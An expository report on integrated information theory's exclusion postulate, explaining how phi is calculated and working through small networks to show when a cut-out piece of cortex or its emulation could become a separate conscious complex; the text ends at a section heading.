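# Integrated information theory's exclusion postulate and isolated pieces of brain

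## What integrated information theory claims, and why isolated brain pieces raise a question

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. It ties experience to how the parts of a physical system affect one another, and it includes a mathematical procedure that should in principle determine whether a system is conscious, how much, and in what way. One of its rules, the exclusion postulate, has the odd consequence that a small piece of brain with no experience of its own inside a working brain might have one if somebody cut it out or built the same piece separately.

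This matters most to people who want to build brains a bit at a time. A whole-brain emulation, still hypothetical, is a computer model that reproduces the workings of an entire brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the usual plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*: scan a particular brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on hardware. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to get the outward results right. Most people use "simulation" for both.

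Nobody has emulated a mammalian brain, and work on mammals tends to start with pieces of cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. A cortical slice is a thin section of cortex, typically a few tenths of a millimetre thick, that physiologists cut from an animal or from surgical tissue and keep alive in a dish. (Researchers who map neural wiring also speak of slices, but theirs are thousands of times thinner and come from dead, chemically fixed tissue.) A cortical column is a narrow block that runs through the full depth of the cortex. Modelled columns are often about half a millimetre across and contain ten thousand or more densely interconnected neurons, though anatomists disagree about how sharp the borders of real columns are.

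Sandberg and Bostrom name cortical columns among the heavily studied neural systems. One of their milestones toward emulating whole brains is a "partial emulation", for example of a retina or of a circuit in the primary visual cortex. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, instead recommend starting with the whole but tiny nervous systems of a roundworm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly. So "slices and columns first" describes the mammalian branch of the field better than the field as a whole. Even the best mammalian data cover only fragments of the brain. The wiring diagram that the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* presents as a landmark covers a portion of mouse visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and ethics out of their report, and Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the criterion of conscious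 experience as too tangled to examine.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, while a cortical column has about ten thousand. Those ten thousand were not a separate conscious subject when they were part of a brain, so it is natural to conclude that they would not be one in a dish or a computer either.

IIT gives a reason to doubt that inference. Under IIT, only the set of neurons with the most integrated information among overlapping sets in a brain is conscious. A column inside an intact brain may therefore lack an experience of its own only because a larger system around it has more integrated information. If that larger system were removed, the column might have the most and so be conscious.

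Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), who work outside Tononi's group, also take exclusion to imply that matter outside a system helps determine whether the system is conscious, so the argument does not depend on an eccentric reading of the theory (*Integrated information theory*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the extreme case of a photodiode, a light sensor with two interacting elements. It would have the simplest possible consciousness, telling light from dark and nothing more, as long as it did not belong to another system with a higher value. If it were wired into such a system, it would have no experience of its own.

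### From experience to physical requirements

IIT has gone through four numbered versions, starting with Tononi's 2004 paper. The third, IIT 3.0, appeared in 2014. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) presents the current version and was published in a journal in 2023 after its release as a preprint. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025), since revised, gives a broader and less technical overview.

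Tononi and his colleagues start with experience and ask what a physical thing would have to be like to account for it, whereas most scientific accounts of consciousness start with the brain and the question of how it produces experience. Tononi's group takes it as given that experience exists, then looks for properties that every conceivable experience must have, which they call axioms. They test each candidate by trying to imagine an experience without it. Tononi and Boly suggest, for example, that someone who tries to imagine a flash and a bang as two separate parts of one experience ends up imagining a single "flashbang". Space, the flow of time and the sense of self fail the test because people can conceive of experiences without them, and can have some of these experiences through meditation or drugs.

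Five properties remain, and for each one IIT has a postulate that restates it as a requirement on a physical system. IIT uses "physical" narrowly, to mean that a thing can be affected and can have effects, as an experimenter could show by observing and manipulating it. The examples below all involve a person who wakes in a bedroom and sees a white wall, the bed and their own body.

| Axiom | In the bedroom | Matching postulate |
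|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: an experience exists for itself | The view is the waking person's own, whoever else may be watching | The system must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information: an experience is specific | The wall is a wall, and it is white | The system's present state must pick out a particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration: an experience is one whole | The left and right sides of the room appear together | The system must do this as a whole, so that dividing it loses something |
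| Exclusion: an experience is definite | It takes in the visual field, no less than that, and not the wall behind the person's head | One definite set of parts must do this: the set with the most integrated information |
| Composition: an experience has structure | The body lies on the bed, and the bed stands in the room | Subsets of the parts must have their own causes and effects within the system, and these can overlap |

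The step from the second column to the third is what Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. For exclusion, the inference needs a further principle, because the fact that an experience has a border does not show which of many overlapping groups of neurons has the matching border. IIT adds the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", and reads "most" as the highest integrated information. The argument about isolated pieces rests on this principle at least as much as on the bedroom wall example. Barrett and colleagues think the exclusion axiom is reasonable, but they single it out as the one that introspection does not make obvious.

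### Units, states and the transition table

Applying the postulates starts with describing the system as a set of units. A unit is a part whose state an experimenter can observe and set, and whose effects on other parts the experimenter can see. In the IIT literature's worked examples, units are simple on-off switches. In a brain they might be neurons, but the theory does not specify this. Tononi and Boly also consider minicolumns (tight clusters of neurons, much narrower than a column) that change state about every 30 milliseconds. The state of the system is the list of its units' states at one moment.

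The system's causal power then goes into a table of transition probabilities. Each row stands for a state the system could be in now, each column for a state it could be in next, and each entry gives the probability of going from the one to the other. IIT assumes that, given the present state of the whole system, the units update independently of one another, so each entry is a product over the units:

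p(next state | present state) = p(next state of unit 1 | present state) × … × p(next state of unit n | present state)

These probabilities describe interventions. Each row of the table shows what the system would do if somebody put it into a particular state, and rows for states that the system seldom or never enters count as much as the rest. A silent neuron can therefore matter in IIT, because it could have fired and the table includes what would have followed.

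A system of n on-off units has 2ⁿ possible states, so the table has 64 entries for three units and about a million for ten. For a column of ten thousand neurons, it would be too large to write out.

Two units are enough to show the idea. Suppose each unit in one pair takes on the state its partner had a moment ago, while each unit in another pair keeps its own state.

| State now | Next state if the units copy each other | Next state if each copies itself |
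|---|---|---|
| Both off | Both off | Both off |
| Only A on | Only B on | Only A on |
| Only B on | Only A on | Only B on |
| Both on | Both on | Both on |

In both pairs, the present state determines the next one with certainty, whereas a random guess would be right one time in four. The pairs are equally predictable, but IIT distinguishes them by which units influence which.

### Which system is conscious, and how much

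Suppose we replace unit A's influence on unit B with chance. In the pair whose units copy each other, B's next state becomes a coin toss, so the next state given by the table has a probability of ½ instead of 1. In the pair whose units each copy themselves, the cut changes nothing because neither unit influenced the other. The first pair is therefore integrated, while the second is two separate things, like the sensors of a digital camera, which together record a picture but do not affect one another.

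System integrated information, written φs ("small phi"), measures how much causal power over itself a system loses when it is divided at its weakest point. Any set of units can be a candidate, and its φs is calculated with everything outside it held fixed in its current state. Among overlapping candidates, the set with the highest φs is a complex, and IIT counts only complexes as conscious.

IIT uses φs to identify complexes and structured information, written Φ ("big phi"), to measure how much consciousness a complex has. Φ comes from a second calculation, which IIT applies only to complexes. For every subset of a complex's units, the calculation finds the subset's cause and effect within the complex. If neither can be reduced to the work of smaller parts, the subset contributes a distinction. A relation binds distinctions whose causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states.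 The distinctions and relations together form the complex's cause-effect structure. Each has an integrated-information value, and Φ is the sum of these values.

The sum can have very many terms. Tononi and Boly cite upper bounds of 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations for a complex of n on-off units. For three units, the limits are 7 distinctions and 127 relations. For ten units, they are 1,023 distinctions and a 308-digit number of relations.

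Whether an isolated column becomes conscious depends on whether its φs is higher than that of any system overlapping it. How conscious it would be depends on Φ, which can be very small even when the column meets that condition. Tononi and Boly think that a brain contains, besides the large complex that carries the person's experience, a multitude of tiny complexes that are not conscious "in any meaningful way". They call these ontological dust, and an isolated column might be dust too. Nobody can check this by calculation. According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has computed these quantities for a realistic model of any physical system, and they argue that the formulas do not yield a well-defined answer for brains. Statements about the φs or Φ of living cortex are extrapolations from toy networks and from what anatomists know about its wiring.

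### Experience as a cause-effect structure

IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure that its substrate specifies. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) call this an "explanatory identity" in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*. According to the theory, the structure fully accounts for the experience. Its Φ is the amount of experience, and its shape is the way the experience feels.

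The best-developed example is the experience of space. In a flat grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, the distinctions include, overlap and join one another as regions of the visual field do, and early visual cortex is wired roughly this way. Barrett and colleagues infer that a simple grid with no activity, if it were a complex, would experience an empty expanse with no sense of time. A slice of visual cortex may well be too little to be someone, with a self or thoughts, but if IIT is right, it could still have an experience.

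Because of this identity, the relevant evidence in IIT is the physical causes and effects among a system's units. Two systems that behave alike, or carry out the same computation, can therefore differ completely in consciousness. For this reason Tononi and Boly deny that present-day computers could be conscious, whatever they come to do, which matters for a slice that exists only in software.

The number of neurons is also a poor guide to consciousness. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet widespread damage to it does not directly affect consciousness, while similar damage to the rear and central parts of the cortex can. Tononi and Boly attribute this difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small, largely independent zones that pass signals mostly one way, so it cannot form a large complex, whereas these cortical regions form a dense lattice. On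 this account, a column's small number of neurons does not rule out consciousness, which depends on how integrated the neurons remain once the column is isolated.

Tononi's group already accepts one case in which cutting a brain changes how many subjects it holds. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cortex. Grasso and colleagues cite these patients as an example of a cortex that has divided into more than one complex. Each half is far larger than a slice or a column and keeps nearly all of its internal wiring.

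## How the exclusion postulate selects one system among many

IIT 4.0 has a fixed procedure for comparing the φs of overlapping systems. It starts from a network's table of transition probabilities and its present state, and ends with a list of complexes that share no units.

### Calculating φs for one candidate

A network of three units contains 7 candidate systems, counting single units and the whole network, and a network of six contains 63. For a column of ten thousand neurons, the number of candidates has 3,011 digits.

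The calculation treats everything outside the chosen candidate as a background condition. To find what the candidate will do next, it holds the outside units fixed in their present state. To find causes, which lie one step in the past, it averages over the outside units' possible earlier states, giving more weight to those more likely to have led to the present. In both cases the outside units affect the results without belonging to the system, and the calculation produces a smaller table that covers only the candidate.

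The next step is to find the candidate's effect state and cause state. The effect state is whichever possible next state has the most intrinsic information:

intrinsic information = p(next state | present state) × log₂ [ p(next state | present state) / p(next state) ]

Here p(next state) is the probability of that next state, averaged equally over all the states the candidate could be in now. The logarithm measures how far the actual present state raises the probability above this average. The factor in front of the logarithm lowers the score of a system whose present state could lead to several next states. A similar calculation run backwards finds the cause state, which is the earlier state that best accounts for the present one.

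If both units in the pair that copy each other are on, their next state will certainly be "both on", which has an average probability of ¼ over the four possible present states. Its intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 ibits. An ibit, or intrinsic bit, is an ordinary bit weighted by a probability. The cause side also gives 2 ibits.

Noise quickly lowers this number. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, describe a network of four perfectly reliable units with 4 ibits of intrinsic information on both the cause and effect sides. When they made one unit do the expected thing only 60% of the time, both values fell to 1.95. Redundancy also lowered the values. When they instead gave one unit the same input-output rule as another, the cause side fell to 1.5 and the effect side to 3.

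A partition then divides the candidate into two or more parts and, for each part, replaces its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both with random noise. Because a partition can cut in one direction only, a system has a φs of zero if it contains a part that only receives signals from the rest. Such a part has no outputs to the rest, so cutting them changes nothing. Every unit in a complex must therefore be able to affect every other unit, at least indirectly.

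For each partition, the loss on the effect side is

φe = p(effect state | present state) × log₂ [ p(effect state | present state) / p_cut(effect state | present state) ]

and the loss on the cause side is

φc = p(cause state | present state) × log₂ [ p(present state | cause state) / p_cut(present state | cause state) ]

where p_cut is the probability after the cut. If the cut raises the probability instead of lowering it, the loss counts as zero. The φs for that partition is the smaller of φe and φc, because IIT requires a system both to be affected by itself and to have effects on itself.

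To find a system's minimum partition, IIT divides each partition's loss by the largest loss that a cut of that shape could cause in any system with the same number of units, then picks the partition with the lowest ratio. The system's φs is that partition's loss before the division. IIT divides the losses because a cut that separates one unit from a large system severs few connections and so tends to do little damage, however tightly knit the system is. Marshall and colleagues prove that the largest loss a cut could cause equals the number of possible connections it severs. In a six-unit system, cutting one unit off in both directions severs 10 possible connections, and splitting the system into halves severs 18.

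The copying pair shows why a tie rule is necessary. Cutting only the influence of B on A lowers the probability of "both on" from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 ibit over one connection. Cutting both influences lowers it to ¼, a loss of 2 ibits over two connections. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and IIT breaks such a tie by using the partition with the larger total loss, so the pair's φs is 2 ibits.

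Marshall and colleagues also compared three networks of four moderately noisy units, all switched off, that differed only in the strengths of their connections.

| Connections | Minimum partition | φs in ibits | φs as a share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical, with no weak point | Two neighbouring units from the other two | 0.34 | 48% |
| Two strong pairs with weak links between them | One pair from the other | 0.15 | 21% |
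| Three strongly linked units and a fourth with weaker links | The fourth unit's outputs to the other three | 0.06 | 10% |

All three networks are connected throughout, so an engineer might call each of them a single system. The second and third have lower φs because each has a fault line, a place where a cut crosses only weak connections.

### Comparing the candidates

Albantakis and colleagues work through a network of three units, a, B and C. The lower-case letter means that a is off, and the capitals mean that B and C are on. Each unit is a noisy switch that adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and comes on with a probability that rises steeply with the total. The probability is about 98% if all its inputs are on and 50% if they balance out.

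The pair aB has a φs of 0.17 ibits, the full network aBC has 0.13, and a on its own has 0.04. The preprint, which Albantakis and colleagues wrote before they changed the treatment of causes, gives 0.06 for a, but the ranking is the same. The other three candidates that overlap aB (B, aC and BC) also have lower values, so aB is the complex. Unit a and the full network both have some integrated information, but under the exclusion postulate neither has an experience, because each overlaps aB, which has more.

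The search then sets aside a and B and looks for the highest φs among the remaining candidates, which here leaves only C. In a larger network, it repeats this step until no candidate remains. Units assigned to one complex cannot join another, but they stay as background conditions for later rounds. Setting units aside in this way leaves their connections intact, whereas a surgeon who removes a piece of cortex changes what its neurons are connected to.

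The absolute size of φs matters little in selecting a complex, as an eight-unit network from Marshall and colleagues shows. Five of its units, A to E, form a ring of strong connections with weaker ones across it. A sixth, F, mostly influences itself, and the last two, G and H, are very noisy but strongly linked to each other. The search finds F first, with a φs of 0.49, then the ring with 0.12, and finally the noisy pair with 0.06. The pair counts as a complex, although its φs is an eighth of F's, because no system that overlaps it has a higher φs. Many other candidates have a φs above zero but are excluded because they overlap the ring, whose φs is higher. These include the system of C, D and E, which lies inside the ring, the ring plus G, which contains it, and the system of A, B and H, which partly overlaps it.

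Marshall and colleagues built the ring up one unit at a time, from A to AB and so on. Intrinsic information rose at every step, but φs stayed low until the fifth unit closed the ring. Each shorter chain had a fault line, because the inputs to its last unit could be cut without cutting any strong connections. By the same logic, a piece taken from a well-integrated system can be poorly integrated itself. To argue that an isolated column would become a complex, one must therefore show that the column's own connections integrate it.

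Two overlapping candidates can also tie for the highest φs, most easily in a symmetrical network. IIT then excludes both, because neither is the unique maximum, and selects the next-highest candidate that isn't tied. Exact ties seem unlikely in living tissue, where no two neurons are quite alike, but are easier to imagine in a simplified computer model made of identical units.

### What decides where the border falls

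Albantakis and colleagues also compare several six-unit networks that are in the same state and have equally noisy units, so only their connections differ. One consists of three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them. Cutting between the pairs does far less damage, relative to the size of the cut, than cutting through a pair. The network therefore splits into three two-unit complexes. Because they are so small, each has a low Φ, with two or three distinctions and at most five relations.

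Another network is called a specialised lattice. Its units have different input-output rules but partly share their inputs and outputs. Many of its subsets have a positive φs, but the whole network has the highest, so it excludes them all. It specifies 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, for a Φ of 11,452 ibits. The argument about isolated pieces of brain assumes that a column is like one of these subsets.

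In a slightly altered version of the lattice, four of the units, A, b, e and f, together have a φs of 0.27, while all six have 0.15. The four are now the first complex, and the other two form a second, weaker one. An observer who saw only what the network did would have no reason to separate the four from the other two, since all six units still interact and could carry out complicated functions together. According to *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, systems excluded in this way exist "at best" from the perspective of some other conscious being. A system whose φs falls just short of the maximum is therefore as unconscious as one with a φs of zero, and a modest change in the wiring can move a unit from one subject to another.

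Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the brain resembles the altered lattice. The whole brain is integrated, but the dense lattice mainly in the rear of the cortex may have a much higher φs than any other part. That would make it the main complex, which carries the person's experience, and the tiny complexes would lie in the remaining regions. If so, the effect of isolating a column depends on where it comes from. A column from the visual cortex probably lies inside the main complex, which excludes it, so isolating it could give it an experience it did not have before. Tissue outside the main complex may already be a tiny complex, or part of one, and isolating it would then at most change an existing experience.

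The postulate must determine the grain of the units as well as their number. A brain described as neurons that update every few milliseconds has different φs values from the same brain described as groups of neurons that update ten times more slowly, and IIT selects the description with the highest φs. A group of neurons can serve as a single unit only if it is more integrated than any system made from its own parts. It does not have to be more integrated than the larger systems it belongs to, because a unit is not itself a subject of experience. A full search would therefore cover every possible set of units at every possible grain.

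### Why only one system?

IIT's case for the exclusion postulate rests on the axiom that experience is definite and on the principle of maximal existence, which is that "what exists is what exists the most".

The axiom does not establish the postulate by itself, because it concerns what a single experience is like, and the postulate concerns how many experiences can share a unit. If aB and aBC both had experiences, each experience could still be definite, with exactly its own content and no more, just as Germany and Bavaria both have exact borders although Bavaria lies inside Germany. Introspection cannot show whether experiences share units, since a person would find only their own experience even if a smaller or larger subject were using some of the same neurons.

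The philosopher Kyumin Moon raised a similar difficulty for the previous version of the theory in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019). He was writing about the parts inside a system, each of which IIT allows only one cause and one effect, but his reasoning bears on whole systems too. He finds the step from axiom to postulate plausible for information and integration, since it is hard to see how parts that produced no information could contribute to an informative experience. He sees no such link for exclusion, because a part could have several irreducible causes and effects and the experience it contributed to might still be definite.

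IIT 3.0 had filled this gap with a form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not posit more causes than necessary. Moon replies that this doesn't show there must be only one cause, since more than one may be necessary. He accepts that if there can be only one, the razor supports choosing the most irreducible, because the weaker ones would have nothing left to cause.

Moon then offers his own repair. He argues that if one part contributed to an experience in two ways at once, the contributions would be superimposed, as if the same patch of someone's visual field were both red and blue. If the part contributed to two different experiences, those experiences would overlap, much as sounds and colours mix in synaesthesia. Both outcomes would violate the axiom, so each part must contribute in only one way.

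The first half of Moon's argument is fairly persuasive for a single experience. The second half, which a defender of exclusion would need for overlapping systems, is weaker. Synaesthesia mixes contents within one person's experience, whereas overlapping systems would be two subjects who share neurons. These subjects need not share content, because according to IIT, what a neuron contributes depends on the whole cause-effect structure it belongs to, and aB and aBC have different structures. The argument works for overlapping systems only with the added premise that experiences with a common physical basis must have common content, and that premise is about as contestable as the exclusion postulate.

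The case for exclusion therefore depends mostly on the principle of maximal existence. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the highest φs is the reason for counting a set of units as one entity, it is also the reason for not counting the sets it overlaps. The conditional is sound, but a critic can reject its "if" clause and say that any φs above zero is reason enough to count a set. IIT itself treats φs as a measure of how much a system exists as one thing, so aBC, with a φs of 0.13, would seem to exist somewhat less than aB, with 0.17. IIT still needs a reason why sharing units with aB means that aBC does not exist at all.

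A defender could argue that crediting a's influence on B to two entities counts it twice, since it is the same physical influence whether we describe the system as aB or as aBC. This is the old parsimony argument in another form, and Moon's reply applies to it as well. The tie rule is also awkward for the principle of maximal existence. When two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, IIT denies that either exists and can grant existence to a system with lower φs. The demand for a definite answer then overrides maximal existence, so the principle cannot be the whole basis of the postulate.

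Tononi's group defends the postulate as part of a good explanation. Elsewhere in the theory, IIT uses the same principle to select a system's cause and effect states, the causes and effects of each subset, and the grain of the units, so it does not need a separate rule for each choice.

If the theory dropped exclusion and counted every candidate with a positive φs as conscious, one waking brain could contain billions of subjects with almost identical experiences. Leaving any one neuron out of a large complex in the cortex gives another candidate, probably with nearly the same φs. Most people would rather accept a somewhat unsupported rule than accept that many subjects. But near-duplicates are only a reason to limit overlap in some way, and exclusion is not the only possible limit. A rule that merged near-duplicates into one subject could leave the column with an experience of its own, because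 the column is very different from the brain around it.

IIT itself used a different limit in Tononi's 2004 paper, which defined a complex as a set of elements with positive integrated information that is not part of a set with a higher value. This ruled out subsets of a stronger system but allowed a weaker system to contain a stronger one. Under that rule, given the φs values above, a alone is still excluded, but aB and aBC are both complexes, and so are the four-unit and six-unit systems in the altered lattice. The ban on all overlap came with IIT 3.0, when *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) made it an axiom that each experience has "unique borders".

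The argument about isolated pieces needs only the older and narrower rule that a piece has no experience while it is part of a more integrated whole. Someone who rejects that rule too, but keeps the rest of IIT, still cannot conclude that an isolated column is unconscious. If any positive φs is enough for experience, a column with a positive φs inside the brain already had an experience before anyone cut it out.

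## What changes when a piece is cut out

The exclusion postulate makes it possible for a piece of brain to gain an experience through isolation, but several other things have to be true as well. For a fragment, meaning any connected piece of neural tissue or of a model of it, the full argument is:

1. While the fragment is part of the brain, its φs is above zero.
2. A larger system that contains the fragment has a higher φs, so the fragment has no experience of its own.
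3. Cutting the fragment out destroys the larger system.
4. The isolated fragment keeps its φs, and no smaller set of units inside it has a higher one.
5. The fragment is therefore a complex, and so is conscious according to IIT.

Premise 1 matters less because exclusion compares φs values after the cut. A fragment with a φs of zero in the brain could in principle have a positive value once isolated, for example if noise from its neighbours had been masking its internal signals. The premise is useful mainly because it makes premise 4 easier to believe, since a fragment that was already integrated only has to stay integrated.

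Premise 2 is a hypothesis about brains, not a calculated result. It is false for fragments from some parts of the brain.

Premise 3 follows from the mathematics, and even a cut in one direction would make it true. The units of a complex must all be able to affect one another, so severing only the fibres that leave a fragment would remove it from every larger complex, even if all the fibres entering it were spared. If a few connections survive in both directions, the larger system can keep a positive φs, but it would have a severe fault line and would exclude the fragment only if its φs were still higher than the fragment's.

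Premise 4 is the one that can fail, because the fragment's φs depends on how incoming signals were affecting its units. Suppose units A and B each come on only if the other and a third unit, outside the fragment, were both on a moment ago. As long as the outside unit stays on, A and B copy each other and have a φs of 2 ibits. If cutting the outside unit's connections leaves the severed ends silent, neither A nor B can come on again. Their φs is then zero, although the connections between them are untouched. Cortical neurons also rely on input from elsewhere to keep them close to firing, so premise 4 could fail in living tissue too. The fragment doesn't lose φs merely because signals can no longer leave it and return through the rest of the brain, since those loops never counted towards its φs.

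The second half of premise 4, that no smaller set inside the fragment has a higher φs, can also fail. A smaller set with a higher φs would then become a complex, so the fragment would still contain a subject, though it would not be one itself. Exact ties aside, an isolated column would contain no experience only if every set of units within it had a φs of zero.

### What an excluded fragment contributes

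According to IIT, a column inside the main complex has no experience *of its own*, but it may contribute a great deal to the experience of the whole person. Exclusion therefore doesn't imply that the column is unconscious tissue that wakes up when isolated. Albantakis and colleagues use the term "Φ-fold" for a part of a complex's cause-effect structure. One example is the set of distinctions that a group of units specifies, together with all the relations that bind those distinctions to others. Changing the group's state or wiring changes its part of the structure, and therefore the person's experience.

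A five-unit network in the preprint by Albantakis and colleagues shows how large such a contribution can be. The units excite and inhibit one another. In the first state they consider, A, B and E are on, while c and d are off. All five units together form a complex with a φs of 1.1 ibits. It specifies 21 of the 31 possible distinctions and 4,760 relations, for a Φ of about 10.8 ibits.

Switching unit E off makes it inactive, meaning it is silent but could still come on. The complex still has five units, its φs and its number of distinctions barely change, and its Φ even rises somewhat because the distinctions now overlap in more ways. The experience would be different but no poorer. Fixing E permanently in the off position instead inactivates it. Because E then has no other possible state, it can no longer make a difference to anything. The complex shrinks to the four remaining units, with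 14 distinctions and a Φ of about 3.3, less than a third of its original value.

E is off in both cases, so a recording made at that moment would be the same. According to IIT, a brain whose neurons were all silent could still have an experience if they were ready to fire, but not if they were all unable to fire.

The four remaining units are also a published example of the change described in the argument about isolated pieces. Exclusion kept them from being a complex of their own while they were part of a larger one, and they became a complex once one neighbour stopped working.

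If a column in the visual cortex contributes in this way, it may account for much of what a person sees in one small region of the visual field. If the column were isolated, the person would lose that contribution. Any experience the column gained would be different, because the cut would remove the relations between the column's distinctions and those of the surrounding cortex, along with any distinctions that had causes or effects on both sides of the cut.

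### Where the fragment was before

The argument as written applies to a fragment that lies wholly inside the main complex. In the eight-unit network that Marshall and colleagues analysed, units C, D and E meet this condition because they belong to the five-unit ring.

A fragment outside the main complex, like the noisy pair G and H in the same network, already contains one or more small complexes. Cutting around such a complex may change very little if its units keep working as before, but cutting through one may leave two smaller complexes or none.

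The third possibility is a fragment that straddles the border, such as A, B and H, which contains two units from the ring and one from the pair G and H. The connection from A to B has a weight of 0.45, while those linking H to the ring have a weight of only 0.033, so the fragment would probably split along the old border instead of forming one complex. If the units on the two sides of a border were more strongly connected, a new complex could combine neurons that had belonged to a person's main complex with neurons that had not.

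Physiologists decide where to cut based on anatomy, and nobody knows where the border of the main complex runs. According to IIT's own hypothesis, a fragment from the rear of the cortex probably lies inside the main complex, which is the first possibility. It is hard to tell which of the three possibilities applies to a slice from the frontal cortex, whose importance for consciousness is more disputed.

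### Four operations that are easy to confuse

Calculating φs involves fixing some units and cutting some connections in imagination, and an experimenter can do superficially similar things to real tissue.

| Operation | Real or imagined | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the surroundings fixed | Imagined | Treats the units outside a candidate system as background, so that its φs reflects only its own units |
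| Noising connections in a partition | Imagined | Replaces signals between parts of a candidate system with coin tosses, to find out how much the system loses |
| Inactivating units | Real | Leaves units unable to change state, and so unable to make a difference to anything |
| Making a physical cut | Real | Severs connections but leaves the units on both sides able to change state |

The φs of a fragment inside a brain comes entirely from the first two operations. It describes the fragment as it is now and doesn't predict its φs after a real cut. The coin tosses used in a partition are a way of measuring integration, and severed nerve fibres need not behave like them.

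Inactivating a fragment's surroundings, in whatever state they are in, is the closest physical equivalent of what the calculation does hypothetically. The preprint's equations freeze the surroundings in their present state for both causes and effects, so the fragment's φs would be exactly the same as before and premise 4 would hold automatically. The published equations do not quite guarantee this, because they calculate causes using the states the surroundings might have been in a moment earlier. Still, in IIT's terms, inactivating all the cortex around a column could isolate it without moving it. If the surrounding cortex were merely quiet and could still respond, it would still exclude the column.

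A region whose connections are cut may form a complex of its own, but an inactivated region cannot. Tononi simulated inactivation in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), the first statement of IIT. His network had twelve elements in three modules, with a "supramodal" module connected in both directions to a "visual" and an "auditory" one, and all twelve formed a single main complex of 61 bits. When he inactivated the four auditory elements, the main complex shrank to the other eight, but its value fell only to 57 bits. Tononi called this value Φ, but it measures how much information can pass both ways across the system's weakest division, so it resembles the modern φs more than the modern Φ. It can therefore stay nearly the same while the complex loses a third of its elements and, presumably, everything they contributed to hearing. The inactivated elements could not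 form a second complex because they no longer responded to anything. If Tononi had cut the connections to the auditory module instead, it might have become one.

### A worked example with four units

The whole argument can be checked by hand in a small network of four units, A to D. Each unit comes on if an odd number of the other three were on a moment earlier. In this example all four start off, and they stay off because zero is even. The values below are this report's own calculations from the equations published by Albantakis and colleagues, not results that they report.

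For the whole network, the present state leads to "all off" with certainty, and only "all off" could have led to the present state. If a partition replaces one or more of a unit's inputs with noise, the number of its inputs that are on is as likely to be odd as even, so the unit is equally likely to be on or off next. A partition therefore removes 1 ibit for every unit that loses at least one input, on both the cause side and the effect side.

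Dividing the network into two pairs cuts two inputs to each of the four units and loses 4 ibits over 8 connections, a ratio of ½. Separating all four units loses the same 4 ibits over 12 connections, a ratio of ⅓. No partition has a lower ratio, because no unit has more than three inputs. Partitions that cut all the inputs to only one, two or three of the units have the same ratio but lose 1, 2 or 3 ibits, and IIT breaks the tie by choosing the largest loss. The φs of the whole is therefore 4.

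The smaller candidates all have less:

- **A pair**, such as A and B, has a φs of 2. With C and D off, A comes on if B was on and B comes on if A was on, so the two simply copy each other.
- **A set of three** has a φs of 1.5. Separating all three units would lose 3 ibits on the effect side. But "all off" could have come either from "all off" or from "all on", which halves the loss on the cause side, and φs is the smaller of the two losses.
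- **A single unit** has a φs of 0, because it has no influence on its own next state.

The whole network is thus the only complex, and every pair is an excluded fragment with a φs well above zero. Each of the network's 16 states gives the same values, so the units don't have to be off. But the result does depend on the tie rule. If IIT chose the smallest of the tied losses, the whole would tie with every pair at a φs of 1.

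If all the connections between the pair AB and the pair CD are cut, and the severed inputs stay "off", A and B copy each other just as they did in the calculation for the intact network, and so do C and D. Each pair has a φs of 2, the same as when the whole network excluded it. Any system that includes units from both pairs has a φs of zero, because the pairs no longer affect each other. One complex has therefore become two, and all five steps of the argument hold.

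The outcome changes with what happens at the cut:

| What happens to the network | φs of AB | Complexes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | ABCD |
| C and D become stuck at off | 2 | AB |
| All connections between the pairs severed, severed inputs stuck at off | 2 | AB and CD |
| Only the connections from AB to CD severed, severed inputs stuck at off | 2 | AB and CD |
| All connections between the pairs severed, each severed terminal fires by itself 10% of the time | 0.96 | AB and CD |
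| All connections between the pairs severed, each severed terminal fires by itself 50% of the time | 0 | None |

In the fourth row, A and B still receive signals from C and D, but they form a separate complex because they can no longer affect C or D.

The last two rows show how premise 4 can fail. Each unit has two severed terminals on it, and when these fire at random, the unit can no longer follow its partner reliably. At 10%, exactly one of the two terminals fires 18% of the time, so A copies B correctly only 82% of the time and the pair's φs falls by more than half. At 50%, A and B each turn on or off at random, regardless of what the other did. Their connection is physically intact but has no effect. Terminals stuck permanently at "on" would not cause this problem. A and B might then each do the opposite of what the other did, but they would do it every time. In this network, the severed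 inputs only have to be steady. In other networks their steady value matters too, as it did for the two units that needed an outside unit to be on.

Cutting off D alone gives a different result. The set ABC keeps its φs of 1.5 and becomes a complex, even though the pairs inside it had a φs of 2 in the intact network. Without D, the present state no longer shows whether C was on or off a moment earlier, and averaging over both possibilities leaves A's present state unrelated to what B did. The φs of each pair therefore drops to zero. (Under the preprint's equations, the pairs would keep their φs of 2 but tie with one another, so ABC would still become a complex.) The ranking of candidates in an intact brain therefore doesn't reliably predict which of them would become a complex after a cut.

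### Noise from outside

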